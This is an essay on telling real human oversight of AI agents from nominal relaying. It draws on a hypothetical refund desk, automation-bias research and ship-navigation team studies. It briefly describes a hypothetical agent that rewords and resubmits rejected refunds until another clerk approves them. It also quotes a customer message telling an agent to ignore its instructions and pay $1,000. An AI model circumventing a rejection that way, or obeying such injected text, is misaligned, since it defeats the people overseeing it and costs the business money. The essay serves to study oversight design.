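# Oversight or relay: how to tell whether a person in an AI workflow exercises judgment

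## What it means to relay and what it means to oversee

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Organisations often arrange this by putting a person between two automated steps, so that nothing passes from one to the other until the person agrees. Some of these people judge the output they receive while others just pass it on, and it can be very hard to tell from the outside which a person is doing.

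At a hypothetical online shop, an AI agent reads each refund request, looks up the order and proposes a refund. A clerk sees the amount and the agent's one-line reason on a screen, and can follow a link to the order history. The clerk clicks approve, and a second agent pays. The clerk handles 400 cases in six working hours, an average of 54 seconds each. Most of the proposals are fine, but occasionally one is bad. For example, a customer who got a refund last week asks again, and the first agent overlooks the earlier payment and proposes a second refund, which looks like any other proposal on the clerk's screen.

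An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal someone has given it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as work that suits an agent, but recommends involving a human in actions such as authorizing large refunds until people have more confidence in the agent. The guide also gives an example of a hostile customer message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000.

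The clerk's approve-or-reject screen is a *permission prompt*, in which an agent asks a person to approve or reject one action. Programmers have seen many of these. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked every user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though on several plans it no longer does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes that earlier default, acknowledges that repeated approvals lead in time to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

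### A test for judgment

The clerk may be a *relay*, a person whose output is determined by the incoming signal, so that they handle bad cases just as they handle good ones. Here the signal is the agent's proposal, and a relaying clerk turns every proposal into a payment. Or the clerk may be exercising *judgment*, which means making their own assessment of a case, one that would have led them to treat a bad case differently. The test is whether the clerk would have treated a bad case differently and whether that would have changed the outcome.

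It is hard to tell whether a person is exercising judgment because the answer depends on cases that may never have come up. On a day when every proposed refund is correct, an attentive clerk and an inattentive one both approve all 400, and their logs are identical. For the same reason, a high approval rate doesn't settle the question by itself, including the 97% that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports for Claude Code's prompts.

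The test should include the outcome because good judgment can fail to change it. Suppose the clerk spots the double refund and clicks reject. The software returns the case to the first agent, which rewords its reason and submits the refund again, this time to a colleague. The colleague approves it and the money goes out.

*Oversight* means both noticing that an automated system is going wrong and being able to change what happens. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when risks require it. Gaube and colleagues assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A shop that has hired and trained a clerk and installed a reject button has not yet met that standard. *Nominal oversight* has the form of oversight, such as a sign-off, without the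 conditions or the effect. Gaube and colleagues warn that it can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so.

A person may exercise judgment about some kinds of fault and not others. A clerk who carefully checks any refund over $500 and clicks through the rest exercises judgment on large refunds and relays small ones. That may be a sensible way to spend 54 seconds, but the shop should know that the clerk is working this way, especially if someone figures out that a $40 refund is never questioned.

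### In the loop and on the loop

The refund clerk is a *human in the loop*, a person whose action an automated process needs before it can continue. A person who only watches the process and can step in is usually called "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the one on the loop to a switch. It finds the boundary between them implicit in an older scale of automation levels. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead.

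Suppose the refund desk were changed so that each refund goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. The screen and the clerk's day would look much the same. But when the clerk went to lunch, all refunds would go through, whereas at the original desk they would all stop.

The clerk at the original desk is indispensable, but that doesn't show that the desk is the safer one. Without the clerk, nobody gets paid, but whether the clerk exercises judgment depends on what happens when a bad case replaces a good one. If the clerk is a relay, the money goes out either way. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without genuine judgment, does not thereby become an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that adopts their distinction, holds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides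 no oversight. In Baum and Laux's account, someone who watches attentively and never needs to intervene still contributes something, because they would have intervened if an output had been defective.

They go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role. In their view, someone whose action the process requires is a component of it and can oversee it only by taking on a separate role, which brings conflicts of interest and a loss of distance. The warning is a good one, but it is less clear whether the classification matters at the refund desk, because a clerk who would stop the double refund protects the shop whether or not the theory counts that as oversight.

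A person's position in the workflow affects what they can notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes people who approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream or inspect a finished product, each of whom sees different information. A user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later commands. Each position also fails in its own way. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision is the strongest but slowest control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. People "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results, notice harm to individuals late.

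### Carriers, approvers and meat proxies

Complaints about humans acting as go-betweens for AI tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Some people only carry text between AI systems. In *I built agmsg so Claude Code and Codex could stop using me*, the developer fujibee describes pasting Claude Code's work into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for review and then pasting the comments back. This happened dozens of times a day, occasionally with the wrong text. fujibee then wrote a small program that lets the two agents message each other. The program could take over the pasting, which is fair evidence that the pasting involved no judgment. fujibee did use judgment in deciding to trust Codex with the tricky code. Other people who carry information contribute more. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) recalls six decades of office work in which people moved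 information between systems that could not communicate, and often interpreted, prioritised and classified it on the way. Someone in that role may be catching errors all day without having been asked to, and a firm that automates the job will learn this only afterwards.

The refund clerk, by contrast, approves actions. The proposal could reach the second agent without the clerk, but the shop relies on the clerk's permission as a check. If the clerk only relays proposals, the shop loses money on bad refunds while believing that a person has reviewed them. If a message channel replaced the clerk, the shop would at least know that no one was reviewing the refunds.

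The term *meat proxy*, which dates from 2026, has been used both for people who relay AI output openly and for people who present it as their own contribution. In *Don't be a meat proxy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) credits it to Niklas Gruhn, who used it for people who blindly paste the output of AI systems to their peers. In Gruhn's example, quoted in Carrigan's *Don’t be a meat proxy for an LLM*, Gruhn asks colleagues a question and gets back a huge answer openly introduced as Claude's. Gruhn objects that this adds nothing, since anyone can ask Claude directly, and that it leaves the recipient to do the reading. Willison also notes that Frank Allenby used the phrase in March. Allenby's *Meat-based LLM proxies* describes the disguised version, in which the proxy talks as if human while a language model writes every word, and any reply goes straight back into the model.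 Allenby complains that arguing with such a person is hopeless because the person is not doing the reasoning.

Gruhn recommends reading the output, understanding it, validating it and then answering in one's own words. He calls the last step "a decent certificate" of having done the rest. It is good but not conclusive evidence, because a person can reword a mistake without noticing it, or have a second model do the rewording. It is better to ask, as with the clerk, whether the colleague would have received a different message if the model's answer had been wrong.

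One person can be in more than one of these situations in the same hour. If the refund clerk pastes the agent's explanation into an email to a customer and signs it, the clerk has become a meat proxy, however carefully the clerk reviews refunds before approving them.

### Automation bias

Haste and boredom account for some relaying, but a clerk who reads every case can still let the bad ones through. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice that it gives. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the report cites, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra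 work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No real AI product was involved, so the figures measure deference to what the radiologists took for AI advice and do not carry over directly to a working clinic. Even so, the radiologists deferred despite having the images in front of them and the training to see the errors.

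A radiologist who examines an image and then accepts the AI's wrong suggestion has passed on the error for that image, just as if they had never looked. But the two failures need different remedies. More time might help a clerk who approves without reading, but it may do little for one who reads the agent's reason first and then finds the order history consistent with it.

People do not always defer to AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than following incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that a system never flags, but its result counts against the assumption that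 anyone working with an AI system will do as it suggests. Because people often reject correct advice, disagreement is also poor evidence of judgment. A clerk who turned down one refund in ten on a whim would look independent without telling good cases from bad ones.

### Why the question matters now

Agents have become much faster, but people still read at the same speed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that agents generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, while industry guidelines and on-screen messages still tell those users to audit, review and double-check. Review can weaken in this way without anyone deciding that it should. Nothing prevents the refund shop from letting its first agent propose 4,000 refunds tomorrow. The same clerk would then have 5.4 seconds for each, and the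 organisation chart would not change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central protection for high-risk AI systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models behind such rules come from earlier systems with identifiable moments when a person could intervene, whereas agents pursue a goal without asking at each step. Companies also use human oversight as a selling point. Gurtu, who runs a technology company, calls "human-in-the-loop" the industry's default safety claim in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie* (2026).

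The claim that a human is in the loop has effects even when it is empty. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the gate-and-switch taxonomy, said in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear this claim, and that their trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Laux also recalled Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", which describes how that human may be blamed for an accident while the technology is not. If a tenth of the 400 payments the refund clerk signed for today turn out to be fraudulent, the clerk may be blamed because the clerk's name is on them.

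An auditor of such a workflow first traces the signal from end to end, using methods from distributed cognition, the study of thinking as something people and tools do together. The auditor then works out what each person adds to the signal, checks whether that person has the time, information and authority to judge, and measures whether the person does judge, for instance by mixing known bad cases in with the real ones. The next step is to check whether the system as a whole catches what its members miss. The last steps are to compare the workflow with what the law requires and to change it wherever it falls short.

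## Tracing how a signal moves through people and machines

Auditing the refund desk starts with finding out what reaches the clerk, where it came from and what happens to it afterwards. In a well-documented example of this kind of tracing, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went to sea on US Navy ships in the 1980s and watched teams of sailors on the bridge work out where their ship was.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls finding his subject almost by chance. In November 1980 he was aboard a ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines, and he went up to the bridge for the last few hours. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes as the ship came in to dock, but the navigation team interested him more. Some of its members did little more than read out or repeat a number. He later found that they made many mistakes and that the team caught nearly all of them.

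### The team as the unit of analysis

In *distributed cognition*, the unit of analysis is the whole group, including its tools. When Hutchins began his project in 1984, he meant to study how individuals think in their natural surroundings. He changed his mind only after his first period of study at sea, and from then on he treated the navigation team as a single computing system.

Information moves through this system as a series of *representations*, the forms in which people or tools hold it or pass it on, such as a spoken number, a mark on a chart or a risk score. Hutchins describes the team's computation as the passage of information from one representation to the next, which lets him use the same terms for what happens in a sailor's head and on paper. He argues that the way a group is organised gives it abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing its members. In a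 computer simulation he ran, more communication did not always help. Critics dispute parts of his theory, but an auditor can use his method without settling that dispute.

A practical reason to start with the team is that the refund clerk can't report information that never appeared on the screen. The first agent leaves the date of the last refund out of its one-line reason, and an interview with the clerk would not reveal this, even if it showed that the clerk was careful and intelligent.

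Hutchins's method, *cognitive ethnography*, is to watch people do their real work, record it in detail and work out from the recordings how the group arrives at its answers. For *Learning from Error* (1989), Seifert and Hutchins observed real operations rather than simulations. They took notes aboard several ships, made long audio recordings on two and recorded sound and video on another. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts, which helped because an observer who doesn't know the work will miss many of the errors. Years later he digitised his videos and went through them again. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, he explains that he wanted to test whether the team coped with disruptions partly through the way its members used their bodies.

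The recordings matter because much of the evidence disappears. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short account of the same fieldwork, each new reading on a gauge or sight replaces the last one, and nobody writes down who carried out which task. The lasting record is a position on the chart. An auditor of AI agents has an advantage because software can store every message between them. But a stored click on "approve", like the mark on the chart, records the result and not what the person looked at beforehand.

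### From the landmark to the chart

One sailor can navigate alone for most of a voyage. Near a harbour, or anywhere else with little room to manoeuvre, the work can become too much for one person, so a team takes over.

The team works with bearings. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, measured in degrees clockwise from north, so a lighthouse due east of the ship has a bearing of 090. The ship must then be somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two lines cross.

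Bazerman (1996), reviewing the book in *Review Symposium*, describes how this works on the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, where a team of up to ten people usually repeats the whole cycle every three minutes:

1. A member of the team announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings.
2. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already picked out. They look through an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark together with a scale of degrees, and read three digits off the scale.
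3. The observers speak the digits over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
4. The recorder writes the digits in a log and repeats them aloud.
5. The plotter, who has the chart, sets each bearing on a hoey, a tool much like a protractor, and draws the line.

Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise the work and interpret the results. No one knows everything that is happening at any moment.

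The same fact has now taken the form of a view through a telescope, a number on a scale, a spoken report, a log entry, an angle on a plastic tool and a pencil line. Each change of form makes the next step easier, but most also discard information. Once the view of a tower has become three digits, nobody later in the process can tell from them whether the observer was looking at the right tower.

Several of these posts only require a person to relay information. If the recorder hears 053 when the true bearing is 035, the recorder's job is to write 053 and say it aloud, which passes the error on. The observers need more skill, since they must find the landmark, take the reading at the right moment and avoid talking over anyone else. But Seifert and Hutchins found that they often worked like "meter readers". They knew what the number was for, but nothing in the job made them think of it as a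 direction, so they often missed errors they could have recognised by thinking about which way they were facing.

The plotter has to think about direction, and the procedure helps. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross, so with only two bearings, a wrong number produces a wrong position with no visible sign of error. The team therefore takes three bearings. Even when everyone has done well, the three lines almost never meet at a single point, but they form a small triangle, which grows when one bearing is wrong.

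An error in the bearing shifts the line by roughly the distance to the landmark times the sine of the error. If the landmark is one nautical mile (about 2,000 yards) away, reading 053 for 035 is an 18-degree error that moves the line by more than 600 yards, which a plotter would almost certainly notice. A one-degree error moves it by only about 35 yards and may pass for ordinary imprecision. The plotter also can't tell from the triangle which of the three lines is wrong.

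Other tools give the team an idea of what to expect. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, explains the three-minute rule. The number of yards the ship covers in three minutes, divided by 100, is roughly its speed in knots, because a knot is about 2,000 yards an hour and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship making 12 knots should therefore be about 1,200 yards further on at each new fix. If the latest position is 600 yards short, someone has made a mistake or the ship has slowed down.

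A trace that follows only the main line of work can miss a parallel check. In an online forum thread named after the chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who had watched this work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 confirmed the account but pointed out that it omitted a second team. That team, in the ship's combat information centre, plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and in case the visual team lost sight of the landmarks. Hutchins's later book does mention the centre.

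### How the teams caught their errors

All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed did their job satisfactorily. The recordings showed that the teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate but detected and corrected "virtually all" of them themselves. Anyone who looked only at the finished positions would have concluded that the sailors rarely made mistakes.

*Learning from Error* is much better evidence of how errors come to light than of how often they do. It doesn't report how many errors were made or caught, or how many each post caught, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of bad bearings a recorder or a plotter stops. Its "virtually all" also covers only errors that a sailor noticed at the time or a researcher noticed in the recordings.

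Many errors came to light when the plotter saw the triangle on the chart. Team members caught many others by watching or listening to the people nearby. The sailors seemed to feel responsible for every part of the process they could contribute to, not just their own post. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who took no part in the calculations and watched how the others did them.

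Seifert and Hutchins identify four things a person needs to detect an error. The first is *access* to the faulty behaviour or some sign of it. The person also needs *knowledge* of the process, or at least an *expectation* about the right result, since otherwise nothing would look odd. They need to pay *attention* and compare what they see with what they expect. Finally, their *perspective* on the work determines which discrepancies they notice.

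One incident in the study shows all of these. At noon a ship lay directly west of a harbour entrance, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching objected that a ship that sailed to that mark would never be back by 1600. The novice should have subtracted the time needed to return from the ship's present position from the four hours, then halved the remainder. If the harbour is an hour away, three hours are left, and the ship can continue west for an hour and a half before turning round.

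The quartermaster could see the marks on the chart, knew how to solve the problem and was paying attention. He was also thinking about the round trip, while the novice was thinking about the ship's speed. If the novice had just called out a distance to someone in another room, that person would have had little reason to doubt it.

Attention is the first condition to fail. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that a heavy workload may cause people to make more errors under stress and leave them less time to notice other people's. They thought this likely but did not measure it.

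To improve the bearing observers' perspective, Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the full circle of directions, instead of the partial display they had, so that they would notice implausible numbers. But an observer who knows roughly what the number should be may start to see that number. If the observers don't know what to expect, more of their errors reach the plotter, but the plotter also receives three readings that nobody has adjusted to fit. The triangle is a good test only if the readings are unadjusted. An AI workflow has the same problem when a reviewer sees the system's answer before forming a view.

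Having an evaluator also involves a trade-off. Someone who stays out of the calculations can check whether the result fits the world outside the window, which nobody else on the team reliably does. This role resembles the separate overseer whom Baum and Laux recommend. However, the evaluator may find an error much later than a person doing the work would have, and the team loses the labour of one of its most capable members. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

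### What a relay can see and what a relay knows

The recorder's job is to write down whatever number comes over the intercom, but a recorder may well say that the number can't be right. Two features of the team make this possible.

One is the *horizon of observation*, the part of the task that each team member can see or hear. The recorder repeats each bearing aloud, so the plotter and everyone else within earshot can hear it. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, the team's work areas are close together, which lets senior sailors watch the others and help or take over when necessary. An observer alone on the wing of the bridge has a much narrower horizon. When people do more of their work in the open, others can catch more errors, although wide horizons also bring more distraction.

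The other feature is overlapping knowledge. Navy novices start with the simplest jobs, collecting readings, and later move on to processing them, so their careers follow the same path as the information. A plotter who receives a strange bearing has probably taken bearings and can guess how an observer might have gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that this match between career and data path is apparently not deliberate, and that such systems need not have it. A firm that automates the entry-level work could lose this match without realising it was there.

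The overlap needs constant renewal because experienced sailors leave and novices replace them. Mistakes help renew it, because when a senior member corrects a bearing out loud, everyone who hears it learns something about how bearings go wrong, including people who will later have to catch such errors. Sometimes the correction is only a complaint or an order to do better, because the person who noticed the error is too busy to explain it.

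These two features explain how someone can have a relay's job and still exercise judgment, which an auditor who classified people by job title would miss. The job description fixes what the recorder must do with a plausible number, but the recorder can still catch an implausible one if they have seen or heard enough to recognize it and can speak up before the plotter draws the line.

However, having the information on the bridge is not enough. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews and control rooms, discusses two warships that collided with merchant vessels, the American destroyer *Fitzgerald* and the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*. It concludes that both crews had sufficient data on radar and other displays but never turned it into a shared picture they could act on. This interpretation was made in hindsight, which makes it easy to say which data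 would have been sufficient. Still, it is a reason to record what people in a workflow look at as well as what is available to them.

### When the gyrocompass failed

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how an engineering breakdown disabled the *Palau*'s gyrocompass while the ship was entering a harbour. The loss disrupted the team's settled way of working because everything else depended on the gyrocompass, which shows which way is north and supplies the scale of degrees in the alidade.

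Without it, the observers could measure only the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark, which is called the relative bearing. To turn that into a line on the chart, someone had to add the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and then make two corrections. *Deviation* corrects for the effect of the ship's own metal on the compass, and *variation* corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north:

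true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

If a landmark is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass reads 10 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees and the variation is 14, the true bearing is their sum, 066. Doing the whole sum separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the compass reading, deviation and variation are the same for all three as long as the ship holds its course, so a team that adds those first needs only five additions, two for the shared part and one for each landmark. Different people can also do different parts of the sum. No one's job description covered any of this, and the ship was moving while the team worked.

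After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new and stable division of labour. Hutchins says it was the kind of solution one would hope to get from a designer. The team thought deliberately about some parts of its response, but nobody designed the way it divided up the mental work. Each member adjusted to what seemed to be needed at their own post, and together these adjustments produced the new arrangement. In Hutchins's view, the organisation found the solution before any of its members did, and they may have understood it only once it was working.

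This single incident shows that a team can reorganise itself without noticing, though not how often that happens. Asking people how their work is organised may therefore produce an honest but wrong answer. Written procedures are no more reliable. AcaWiki reports that even in ordinary conditions, the real division of labour on the bridge looked very little like the official one, because the sailors kept helping each other. *From 911 to Hospital (2026)*, a paper on AI in emergency medicine, says that designers of hospital technology often fail to anticipate how information really travels, and that a new system can then disrupt how staff communicate. An auditor should watch the work being done, and trace it again whenever the tools change.

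### The same method in a cockpit

Hutchins later applied the method to a more automated workplace. In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), he and Tove Klausen analysed a recording of a three-person airline crew in a flight simulator. They followed information from one representation to the next, as Hutchins had done on the ship.

For example, an instruction to climb to a new altitude enters the cockpit as a controller's voice on the radio, which all three crew members can hear. One pilot reads the altitude back to the controller, and the crew set it on an alerting device, which warns them as the aircraft nears that altitude or strays from it. The altitude has now existed as speech, as a number in several people's memories and as a setting on an instrument.

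If one pilot mishears the altitude, the controller may notice when the pilot reads it back, and so may either of the other two crew members. The alerting device can't detect the mistake, because it only compares the aircraft's altitude with the number on the dial. It protects against departures from the setting, but not against a wrong setting. The people who can catch a wrong setting are those who heard the original instruction. The evidence is a short stretch of one simulated flight, so, as with the ships, it shows ways a crew can catch an error but not how reliably they do it.

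### Writing down the trace

An auditor can trace a signal by starting with the event that triggers the workflow and listing each representation of the signal in order. For each one, the auditor records who or what receives it, in what form it leaves, and what else the receiver can see or hear that might show it to be wrong. Process diagrams usually leave out this last item, which is the most important for oversight because it establishes whether the receiver has any way to detect an error.

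The list should cover what happens after a rejection as well as after an approval, and include any parallel check like the Navy's radar team. It is best to fill it in while watching real cases. It also helps to follow one error through the whole list and mark the first point where someone could have recognised it and the last point where someone could have stopped it. With the misread bearing, the observer could have recognised the error at once, and the plotter could have stopped it.

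At the refund desk, the error to follow is the double refund.

| Representation | Who receives it | What leaves | What else the receiver can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | First agent | An amount and a one-line reason | The order, including last week's refund |
| The amount and the reason | Clerk | A click on approve or reject | The order history, through a link |
| An approval | Second agent | A payment | The amount and where to send it |
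| A rejection | First agent | The same refund with a new reason | Its own earlier proposal |
| The refund with a new reason | A colleague of the clerk | A click on approve or reject | The order history, but not the first clerk's rejection |

The earlier payment drops out of the signal in the first row. Mitchell and colleagues observe that current agents present their own processing on their own terms, and the one-line reason is an example, since it gives only the agent's case for paying. The clerk can find the earlier payment only if the linked order history lists past refunds, and even then needs the time and the habit of looking. If the history lists only purchases, even the most attentive clerk is a relay for this kind of error. The desk also lacks what helped the recorder on the ship. Each clerk works alone at a screen, no one overhears a rejection, and a clerk hired after the agents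 arrived may never have processed a refund by hand.

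## Working out what each person adds to the signal

A trace of the refund desk shows what reaches the clerk and what leaves, but not what the clerk does in between. Two clerks with the same screen and buttons may do quite different things. The auditor next asks what each person in the trace does to what they receive.

A person who receives a signal may *pass it on* with its content unchanged. They may *translate* it into a form the next person can use, often adding some context. They may *check* it by comparing it with something else and holding back whatever fails the comparison. Or they may *decide*, treating the signal as one consideration among several and choosing an outcome, possibly one not proposed in the signal.

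Someone who passes everything on is a relay. Checking and deciding take judgment, if the person really does them. Translation is harder to classify because it can take great skill and still leave every error intact. A court interpreter, for example, should translate a lie accurately, without correcting it.

Job titles are a poor guide to what each person adds. The sailor who wrote down bearings on Hutchins's ship had a relay's job but could still notice a number that made no sense. Overestimating what someone adds is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an organisation that calls someone a reviewer or a manager tends to assume that the person is reviewing or managing.

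### Human input as a step in a computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole workflows by how far the output can depend on what a human says. It borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that runs as usual, except that at certain points it writes down a question and an outside source, called the oracle, replaces it with an answer. Here the AI workflow is the program and the human is the oracle.

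A human's answer to a program's question may make no difference, so Chiodo and colleagues define a *real query* as one after which the program can take more than one path, and those paths can end in different outputs. The human can also stop the program, so that it produces nothing, but Chiodo and colleagues don't count this as a different output.

Write x for the case, g for the machine's computation and h for the human's answer. In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries:

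output = g(x), or nothing if the human stops the process

When a route planner offers a driver a single route, the driver can take it or ignore it but can't influence which route is offered. In mathematical terms, the planner computes a total function, one that has an output for every input, and it needs no help from the driver to do so.

In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, and the human's answer is the output:

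output = h(g(x))

Here the planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. Computer scientists call this pattern a many-one reduction.

*Involved interaction* has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on the earlier answers. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may then suggest the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program can consult its oracle as often as it needs.

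Under trivial monitoring, the human is a relay in the sense that any output is the machine's own, but they can still exercise judgment by refusing it. For example, a driver might reject the only route offered because it crosses a flooded bridge. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that such a gatekeeper may be crucial for safety. A driver who always taps the top option on a list is also a relay, even though an endpoint setup lets them choose. The formal type of setup limits what a person can contribute, but the auditor still has to find out how much they do contribute.

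The refund desk may fall short even of trivial monitoring, in which a person can let an action through or stop it. If the first agent resubmits every rejected refund until a colleague approves it, the clerk cannot stop any refund. Chiodo and colleagues designed their definition of a real query to exclude such cases, where "all roads lead to Rome".

Chiodo and colleagues also describe two ways a setup can contain real queries and still be a sham. The machine may send the person questions it could answer itself, such as what 1 + 1 is. Or it may request genuine human judgment, but the answer may not affect the rest of its work. An auditor can look for both by tracing what depends on each human answer. This is laborious, and Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is much easier to show that there is a human in the loop than to show how much that human will have to do.

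The mathematics does not account for human limits. Any fixed series of questions is equivalent to one large question at the end, so 20 yes-or-no questions equal one choice among 2^20, or 1,048,576, options. A person who can answer the 20 questions could not work through a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people the most chances to notice problems and bring in their own values, though it also makes the process harder to predict. They warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement. A refund clerk who clicked through ten questions per case would nominally have more influence but might have less time to think.

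### When only the voice is human

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, built something close to a perfect relay. A person heard words chosen by a chatbot through an earpiece and repeated them aloud as they arrived. People can do this in their native language with a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds, and can attend to other tasks at the same time. Corti and Gillespie call this combination of a human body and a program's words an *echoborg*.

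Three studies compared people who spoke face to face with an echoborg, a person who voices a chatbot's words, with people who dealt with the chatbot through a text interface. One was a Turing test, in which participants try to tell a program from a human. The human speaker did not improve the chatbot's chance of passing, but participants rated the chatbot as more human-like when a person spoke its words. In another study, participants had to decide whether the other party was voicing a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think the person was pretending. In the last study, participants did not know that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg sensed nothing robotic, unlike those who used text.

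The chatbots of 2015 talked superficially and easily lost the thread, which gave listeners far more clues than current AI systems do. Participants who were looking for a program still detected it when a person spoke its words, but most of those with no reason to look did not. These laboratory conversations don't show how often colleagues would be fooled at work, but they are a good reason not to rely on a recipient's impression that the person they dealt with was thinking.

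Most people who relay information know more than an echoborg's speaker needs to, and a workflow may depend on that knowledge without anyone having planned it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the response to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system sent the monitoring office a short fire alert without the exact location. The employee on duty, who was working alone on his third day, had to phone a guard to climb to the attic and look. The guard took the wrong staircase and ended up in the attic of the building next door. The employee had passed on what he received, but the guard needed someone who could add to it.

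### Getting a doctor to listen

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose in time. A team at Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates each patient's risk. It went online in Duke's emergency department in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

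In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins followed the system's introduction for two years, according to PS News (2023). Elish had already written about its development in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, the app alerted a rapid response nurse, who contacted an emergency physician, who made the final decision.

A process diagram would show a nurse phoning a doctor with a risk score, but not how the doctor responded. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* recounts that doctors sometimes met these calls with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm". The calls also upset the usual hierarchy, since a nurse was prompting a doctor to consider a diagnosis.

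The nurses made the alerts acceptable, drawing on what they knew of the team's schedules, as Sarro and Elish discuss in Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins found that nurses chose strategically how to communicate the scores, and managed the hierarchy and the feelings involved. They call this *repair work* because a new system breaks working relationships and someone has to mend them. The hospital's nurses did most of this work, which often goes unseen.

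The nurses did more than relay the score because they knew the doctors they were calling. A pop-up message on the doctor's screen would have shown the same score, but without regard to when the doctor could take it in. This is translation, and it required judgment, though mostly about the doctor. The published summaries contain much less about whether a nurse would have treated a false alarm differently from a true one. An auditor at Duke would want to know how often nurses looked at the patient or the records before calling, and whether they ever held an alert back or told the doctor that they doubted it.

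A nurse who translates alerts tactfully can make a false alarm as persuasive as a true one, and a doctor who has learned to trust that nurse may assume the nurse has vetted the score. Neither Elish and Watkins's summary nor the accounts based on their work report that this harmed a patient. A likelier harm is that a second hospital could buy the software, leave out the nurses' work because no diagram shows it, and find that its doctors ignore the alerts.

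### Radiologists who questioned the machine

Radiologists in the same hospital department have much the same title and training, so they are a good test of how far titles can mislead. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and over 500 hours in a large US teaching hospital, where they observed 40 radiologists in three departments and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at an AI tool's result. The two differed in most cases, and the tool did not show how it had reached its result.

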